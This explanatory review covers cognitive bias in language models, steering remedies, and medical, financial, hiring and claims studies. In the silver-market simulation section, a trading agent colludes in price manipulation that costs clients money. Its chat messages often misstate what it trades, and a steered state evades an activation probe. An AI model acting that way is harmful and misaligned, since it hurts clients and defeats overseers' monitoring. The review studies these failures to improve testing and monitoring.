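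Being able to move a bias score over a wide range is useful in a simulation but doesn't show that a method can remove the bias. Liu and colleagues adapted the disease problem to present "will save 200 people" and "will result in 400 people dying" side by side. The model's answer is scored from 0, a strong preference for one wording, to 4, a strong preference for the other, so an unbiased model should score 2. The steering methods could move the score across almost the whole scale, but minimizing it would replace one framing effect with another.

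Valentino and colleagues compared steering with a prompt containing four solved examples as ways to remove belief bias. Steering did better, and the examples lowered accuracy in most models. But four random examples are a weak form of prompting. In Llama 3.1 8B, they reduced accuracy to 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the model may have misunderstood the format.

Step-by-step reasoning is a stronger competitor to steering. In the experiments by Bertolazzi and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 82 to 95 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 87 to 97 per cent in Qwen3-14B, where it also almost eliminated the content effect. These models are larger than the ones Valentino and colleagues steered, so the figures can't be compared directly. Reasoning also takes more time and text than steering, which adds very little computation. But anyone who can prompt a model can use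 reasoning, without the access to activations that steering requires.

### Controls for a convincing result

Each of the problems in these experiments has a fairly simple remedy.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Repeat the experiment with many random vectors of the same length | Any disturbance would have the same effect |
| Fixed capability cost | Compare methods at strengths that cause the same loss on other tasks | The bias falls because the model is damaged |
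| Unseen items | Choose the layer and strength on one set of scenarios and report the results on another | The setting was lucky or fits one template |
| Natural activation range | Keep the steered activations within the range found on ordinary prompts | An extreme push works through an unrelated route |
| No reversal | Report the signed score and the magnitude at every strength | The method has replaced the bias with its opposite |

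With 100 random directions, the researcher can count how many reduce the bias at least as much as the learned one. If 30 do, the learned direction is not unusually effective. But random vectors of the same length may damage the model more or less than the learned direction, so the researcher should also compare directions at strengths that lower scores on other tasks equally. Suppose a learned direction lowers the bias by 12 points and scores on other tasks by 5 points, while random directions of the same length lower the bias by 10 points and the other scores by 1. The learned direction looks better at equal length, but random directions might reduce the bias more if they were strong enough to lower the other scores by 5 points as well.

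The capability tests should include questions where the cue that usually triggers the bias is useful information. For example, a model steered against anchoring should ignore a number from a slot machine but still consider the asking price when it values a house. General benchmarks can miss the loss of this ability because few of their questions depend on weighing a number that someone else has suggested.

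Unseen items should differ from those used to calculate the direction in more than names and numbers. A direction calculated from business decisions could be tested on medical or household ones, with the answer options in both orders. To establish the natural range, the researcher can measure how far activations extend along the direction on ordinary prompts, then report each steering strength as a fraction of that range. A good starting point is to steer with a mean difference without rescaling it, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did.

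Checking for reversal requires both scores. Steering could reverse the bias on half of the items, which would bring the signed average to zero even though the answers still depended on the trigger as much as before.

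## What is known about bias in medical, financial and other high-stakes decisions?

Researchers have mostly studied these decisions in simulations, using exam questions, invented patients, mock job applications and a replayed silver market. The clearest effects come from a patient or trading partner who keeps pressing for one answer. The evidence for an effect from a single misleading sentence is weaker, and none of the studies measured what happened to real patients, clients or applicants.

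### Patients who push a diagnosis

Early clinical tests added a biasing cue to an exam question. One of these tests, BiasMedQA (2024), found that such cues can lower a model's accuracy, according to Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, extended the idea to conversations. They took 1,273 multiple-choice cases written in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had GPT-4o-mini play the patient. The standard patient gave a full and balanced account. The biased patient believed a plausible wrong answer, stressed the symptoms that fitted it and played down the others without leaving them out. The model being tested talked to the patient for three rounds, without seeing the written case, and then chose one of four options.

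| Model | Correct, standard patient (%) | Correct, biased patient (%) | Fall (points) | Fall if o1-mini makes the final diagnosis (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

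In most of the extra errors, the model gave the patient's own mistaken diagnosis. With biased patients, this happened in 81 per cent of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, or about 61 per cent of all consultations. A patient who plays down symptoms also makes the case harder, which could account for part of the fall in accuracy. But when o1-mini, an early reasoning model, held the whole conversation itself, its accuracy fell only from 87.2 to 85.1 per cent, so the biased patients still gave a capable model enough information.

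Changing the prompt helped little, as in most of the earlier experiments on warnings. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised every model's accuracy with biased patients, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Asking them to look out for the patient's bias changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Telling them to separate facts from opinions before deciding made four of the six models worse. Lowering the temperature didn't help either.

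Zuo and colleagues got much larger gains by passing the finished conversation to o1-mini for the diagnosis. Accuracy with biased patients rose by 10 to 39 points in five of the six models, which they describe as recovering about 90 to 140 per cent of the loss. However, o1-mini was also more accurate with standard patients, so much of the gain comes from its being better at diagnosis overall. The last column of the table shows how much the patient's bias still mattered, and with GPT-4o as the interviewer it mattered more than before. One likely reason is that the record passed to o1-mini included replies in which the interviewer had already accepted the patient's story. Having the reasoning model question the patient directly worked better, although it costs more.

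The experiment shows that this kind of pressure can ruin a diagnosis. But the simulated patients were unusually stubborn and all six models date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures are weak evidence of how much current models would yield to it.

### Misleading details in clinical questions

In *HIVMedQA*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2025) rewrote complex HIV care cases so that a single cue invited one of three errors: giving too much weight to a recent patient, giving too much weight to a common condition, or keeping the current treatment. The models gave free-text answers, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 5 against an expert's. Among the models that did worse on the rewritten cases, average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.32 points.

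Individual cases changed more, but not always in the way the bias predicts. When a prompt mentioned a recent patient with similar symptoms who had lung cancer, the average score of NVLM-D, a model with 72 billion parameters, fell from 5 to 2.6, but the model did not diagnose lung cancer. That looks more like distraction than recency bias. Adding a sentence that suggests no diagnosis instead would show how much of the fall comes from distraction alone. Meditron 3, a medical model, gave a better example of recency bias. When a prompt mentioned a recent treatment with pancreatitis as a side effect, it wrongly named pancreatitis as the main adverse effect in the new case.

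Diyasena and colleagues instead classified errors on ordinary questions. They put 193 questions from a British exam for hospital doctors to GPT-5.2, three times in its fast Instant mode and three times in its slower Thinking mode. Instant was right 94.8 per cent of the time and Thinking 97.2 per cent. Going by the majority of each mode's three answers, Thinking alone was right on six questions and Instant alone on one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.125).

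Two reviewers then classified the 46 errors by reading the model's explanations. In Instant mode, the most common types were misreading the question (9 of 30 errors) and availability bias (7 of 30). Availability bias was also among the most common types in Thinking mode (4 of 16). In one of those 16 errors, the model dismissed the correct mechanism as "too trivial" and argued for a wrong one. The labels describe how the explanations read, and without a control version of each question, they can't show whether the familiarity of a diagnosis caused an error.

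### Who needs support?

A decision can depend on how a contested term is defined, as well as on misleading cues. Disability boards in Poland decide whether a person is unable to meet their "basic life needs" alone and therefore needs long-term care. For *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues gave fictional cases of autism, ADHD and similar conditions to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To test for anchoring, the researchers put all the person's difficulties at the start of the description instead of spreading them out. To test for stereotyping, they attached a photograph of the person looking unhappy.

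Neither change had a significant effect on people or models. This is weak evidence that people or models are immune to these biases, because the samples were small and the changes may have been too subtle. The anchoring test also changed the order of relevant facts, which is quite different from introducing an irrelevant number.

The groups differed more in how they understood the rule. Physicians granted support in 3.7 of ten cases on average and the models in 3.6, while psychologists granted it in 5.4. Yet physicians and psychologists rated the people's level of functioning similarly. Most physicians and most models took basic needs to mean things like eating, washing and moving about, whereas most psychologists included communication and relationships. Comparing control and treatment prompts would not reveal a narrow definition, so users of such a model have to check its definitions separately.

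Wodziński and colleagues also call both groups inconsistent, because assessors' ratings of functioning did not predict how often they granted support. The researchers seem to have compared each assessor's totals. If so, an assessor could still have granted support to exactly the people they rated lowest.

### A silver trader under pressure

The most detailed financial experiment is in *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), a working manuscript last updated in November 2026. It simulates a market based on the court record of a case about banks that coordinated their silver trades. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, plays the silver trader at Deutsche Bank. In each episode, it reads dated chats from 2007 to 2013 and trades on five days in 2011. Over those five days, UBS, the other bank, asks it six times to help push the price up or down. The model can see its clients' stop-loss orders,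 which trigger automatic trades at a set price. Pushing the market through that price costs those clients money.

Margolin kept the requests the same but varied the words around them, and ran ten episodes with each wording. An agent "went along" if it traded in the direction UBS asked for.

| UBS's wording | What the added words suggest | Went along (of 60 requests) | Agreed in writing on days without trading | Clients' losses over ten episodes |
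|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing added | 5% | 20% | $0.76m |
| Loss | Both banks lose if the plan fails | 25% | 80% | $1.77m |
| Gain | Both banks profit if it works | 10% | 13% | $1.21m |
| Blame | As for loss, and it depends on the agent | 33% | 69% | $2.81m |
| Credit | As for gain, thanks to the agent | 18% | 28% | $1.27m |

Loss wording (*p* = 0.007) and blame wording (*p* = 0.0003) both raised participation above the neutral level. This framing is looser than in the disease problem because the neutral request doesn't mention any stakes. In one blame episode, UBS wrote in its first request that both banks were "underwater", although the agent held no silver and had lost nothing that day. Comparing loss with gain is fairer because both add a stake. With blame counted as loss and credit as gain, participation was 15 points higher under loss wording than under gain wording (*p*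 = 0.001).

Nearly all of the effect came early in each episode. The reported rates imply that 31 of the 35 requests that loss and blame agents went along with were among the first two. The requests always came in the same order, so the later ones may simply have been harder to go along with.

What the agent said was a poor predictor of whether it traded. It often agreed but did not trade under loss wording, and often traded without agreeing under blame wording. When Margolin asked the model whether a request was market manipulation, the probability of "yes" fell from 27 per cent under neutral wording to between 12 and 15 per cent under the other wordings. That probability was about the same whether or not the agent then went along with the request. The agent's unprompted reasoning was more informative, mentioning misconduct for 52 of the 245 requests it declined and none of the 55 it went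 along with.

Memos from management about recent profits or losses increased the agent's own trading by a factor of 10 to 19 but did not make it collude more. When a second bank endorsed each request, participation under credit wording rose from 18 to 40 per cent. The second model, Ministral 3 14B, showed no effect of wording. It went along with 27 per cent of neutral requests, 23 per cent of loss requests and 33 per cent of blame requests, with five episodes for each wording.

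### A loss state that produced refusals

If loss wording works by putting the model into a "loss state", adding that state directly should also make the model collude. Margolin tested something close to this. He took Gemma's activations on long lists of phrases about loss, blame, gain or credit, and subtracted its activations on a neutral document. He then added the difference at layer 22, at twice its natural size, throughout new episodes.

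Injecting the loss and blame states made the agent refuse all 60 requests in words, call them collusion or a crime, and say it would report UBS, although in two cases its trades still matched what UBS wanted. It refused 3 of 30 requests with nothing injected and none of 30 with a random direction injected. With the gain and credit states injected, it went along with 19 of 60 requests, compared with 4 of 30 with nothing injected (*p* = 0.051). Loss raised collusion more than gain did when described in words, but it produced refusals when injected as a state.

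One reason is that the model represents the two "losses" differently. The direction from the documents was almost perpendicular to the one from UBS's loss requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.01 to 0.05. But the UBS direction didn't work as expected either. Margolin had predicted that adding it at layer 12 would make the agent more willing to go along, but compared with random directions, adding it lowered the probability of going along by 6.4 points and subtracting it raised the probability by 9.2 points.

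The conversation so far seems to matter more than the state at any one moment. After a neutral conversation, framing only the latest request raised the probability of compliance from 18 per cent to between 25 and 30 per cent. After a framed conversation, the probability was between 34 and 45 per cent even when the latest request was neutral. In another test, Margolin switched each document state on for a single direct request after the same neutral history. All four states, including loss and blame, made the agent sell in at least 9 of 10 replies, against 1 of 10 with no state. The loss state therefore raised compliance with a single request, although it produced refusals over a whole episode. Margolin attributes this to early refusals, which stay in the transcript and shape later replies. This is plausible, but the direct request tested only one moment in one episode.

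In Che and Li's terms, the injected states can control the agent's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that they cause the framing effect. The closest thing to an installation test used the state left by UBS's blame messages and carried it through neutral episodes. Participation was 13 per cent, compared with 5 per cent with nothing added and 33 per cent with the words themselves. The installed state therefore reproduced

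$$\frac{13 - 5}{33 - 5} \approx 0.29$$

of the effect, which is not reliably different from zero in five episodes (*p* = 0.28). A bank that subtracted a "loss direction" from its trading agent could not assume that the agent would then resist loss wording.

These findings rest mainly on one small model, one market and few episodes. The 60 refusals come from ten episodes in which each reply influenced the next, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent results. Margolin also chose layer 22 after trying many layers, and during that search random directions moved the probability of going along by up to 20 percentage points.

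### Refunds, claims and courts

The closest controlled evidence on lending comes from other decisions to approve or deny a request. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, studied models that decide refunds and insurance claims under a written policy after reading three similar past cases. For 65 borderline requests under paraphrases of real policies, they changed only the recorded decisions in the past cases, from "deny" to "approve". The approval rate rose by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 33 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna.

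Following past decisions isn't always a bias. Where a policy leaves room for discretion, past decisions show how the company uses it, and following them treats similar customers alike. But the effect also occurs when the recorded decisions contradicted the rules, so a model could repeat a few past errors with new customers.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often after reading cases that deserved approval than after reading cases that deserved denial. Perhaps a borderline request looks weaker next to strong ones. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would approve (25 points) as on those they would deny (23 points), so it doesn't seem to correct mistakes. All these figures are for close calls, and the average effect across a company's ordinary requests would probably be smaller.

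In law, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that simulated jurors hold on to early impressions and decide partly by ideology or affinity. Its mock court leaves out cross-examination and discussion among jurors, either of which might correct a first impression. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a neater test for anchoring. The prompt mentions the total of two dice before a shoplifting case and asks for a sentence of 3 to 9 months. The test adapts an experiment by Englich and colleagues (2006), in which irrelevant random numbers influenced even experienced legal professionals. But seven of the eleven possible totals are also possible sentences, so ruling out copying would require comparing totals outside the sentencing range, such as 2 and 12.

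### Hiring and an edit inside the model

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied demographic bias, which differs from the cognitive biases above, but it is a rare test of an internal remedy on realistic decisions. Models were shown real CVs with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate, and were asked whether to interview the person. All prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple prompts, but when the prompt added a company's name and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models consistently favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. Their written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and did not reveal the bias.

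In the open models, Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations. They found a direction **u** for race and another for gender from a separate set of artificial examples, scaled to length 1. At each layer they moved every activation to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (b - \mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{u}$$

If activations along **u** average 4 for one group and 8 for the other, the edit sets the activation along **u** to 6 for every CV. Unlike ordinary steering, this removes the gap between the groups, at least along that direction.

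The differences in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by less than 0.5 per cent in Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1 to 3.7 per cent in Gemma 3 models. The edit also reduced bias when the only clue was membership of the alumni network of a college such as Howard or Georgetown. Since the directions came from artificial examples, they transferred well to new material.

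The method may not work for anchoring or framing. An employer should ignore race in every application, so removing it discards nothing relevant to the decision. But a suggested number is sometimes useful evidence, and the method would remove that evidence too. Anchoring also doesn't involve two fixed groups from which to calculate a midpoint.

### From test scores to harm

A test score measures how a model behaves when the trigger for a bias is present, but harm also depends on how often the trigger occurs and whether anyone catches the error. Zuo and colleagues estimate 258 to 390 extra wrong outcomes per 1,000 consultations for the two most affected models, assuming that every patient insists on a wrong diagnosis. If one patient in ten did so, there would be 26 to 39 extra wrong outcomes. If clinicians also caught half of these, 13 to 20 would remain.

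Scores from simple tests also do not show which models are vulnerable. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about three points apart with standard patients, but with biased patients one lost 22 points and the other 7. The hiring models looked fair until the prompt resembled a real job opening. Diyasena and colleagues cite reviews in which performance was roughly 30 per cent lower on tests of clinical competence than on knowledge exams. A low bias score on short vignettes is therefore poor evidence of safety in long conversations, and the harm may be smaller than a high score suggests if the trigger is rare.

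### When a biased model advises a biased person

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people who reported medical training to answer exam questions, read a model's analysis, and then revise their answers if they wished. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 2.8 per cent of cases. This rate was zero when the analysis came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.6 per cent when it came from a small instruction-tuned Llama model.

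Participants cited trust in the model as an authority in 59 per cent of the coded cases. Others focused on one phrase in the analysis or on a danger it raised. One participant abandoned a correct answer about a patient who heard well because the model mentioned possible undiagnosed hearing loss. Participants who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3 per cent of the time when the model was wrong, but also 5.6 per cent of the time when it was correct, so some of these changes may just be second thoughts. A comparison group that reconsidered without any advice would be needed to estimate how many.

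The larger problem in this experiment was that participants ignored good advice. When a participant was wrong and the model was right, the participant switched to the correct answer only 36 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1 answered 87 per cent of its questions correctly, so people who copied its answers would have done much better than most participants.

A model's agreement is weaker evidence that a patient is right when the model's opinion depends on the patient's. Suppose Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 each agree with 90 per cent of patients who are right about their diagnosis. In the simulation, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with about 16 per cent of mistaken patients, so its agreement should multiply the odds that a patient is right by 0.90/0.16, or about 5.6. GPT-3.5 agreed with 61 per cent of mistaken patients, so its agreement should multiply the odds by only about 1.5. A patient who treats GPT-3.5's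 agreement as an independent second opinion will become far too confident.

A model can also start out neglecting the same things as its user. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 137 physicians on which preventive measures to discuss with a patient. The rankings were very similar (average correlation 0.83). Physicians are known to neglect advice on diet, exercise and weight in short visits. In the study, 38 per cent of physicians gave this advice priority in such visits, but only 9 per cent of the simulated physicians did. The prompts told the models to act as physicians in 2017, so the comparison partly measures imitation. When the models revised the physicians' own ratings in a separate test, the expected years of life gained per chosen measure typically rose a little for long visits, but stayed level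 or fell for short ones.

### What a deployer can test and change

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run a paired test on their own cases. An insurer could take 200 past claims, run each with and without a suspected trigger, such as a previous assessor's opinion, and count the decisions that change. Suppose 24 change from deny to approve and 8 change the other way. The net shift is 16 out of 200, or 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points, but 32 decisions (16 per cent) changed in total. Running the unchanged prompt twice shows how many of those changes are random. The test should use full-length prompts and conversations, since short ones can fail to reveal a bias, and the insurer should repeat it whenever the model or the prompt changes.

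The simplest remedy is to leave out information that the decision doesn't need. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models that grade other texts, and seven gave lower scores when the prompt included details of an earlier evaluation. In one industrial test with 441 samples, wrong earlier verdicts reduced accuracy by 7.8 points. A warning removed the estimated loss, but that estimate was uncertain by about five points either way. Leaving out the earlier verdict makes a warning unnecessary. Names and photographs can often be left out too, although a college or club may still reveal the same information as a name.

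Some information that can bias a model is also evidence, such as a patient's own theory or a record of past claims. In these cases, a deployer can ask the model for two answers in separate calls, first without that information and then with it, and send the case to a person if the answers differ. The first call should contain only the facts of the case, because a summary from an earlier conversation may already reflect the user's view. A clinician can also write down a diagnosis before reading the model's, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did. This leaves a record if the clinician then changes the diagnosis for the worse, though it doesn't prevent the change.

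Agents that can trade, pay or approve things need their actions monitored as well as their messages. Across Margolin's experiments, the agent agreed in chat to only 7 per cent of the requests it complied with, and to 10 per cent of those it did not. A monitor that read only the chat would have missed most of the collusion.

Deployers who run an open model can also monitor and steer its activations. Margolin's probe predicted whether the agent would go along, with an AUC of 0.93, but the wording, the date and the agent's earlier behaviour alone gave 0.90. Steering towards refusal lowered participation at one request from 39 to 29 per cent, while steering in a random direction lowered it to 38 per cent. In a harder test, the steered activations no longer set off the probe, but the agent still sold under the loss and blame states, so the failure of the repair was visible only in its trades.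 Steering can also damage the skills the job requires, so any such edit needs a test of those skills too.
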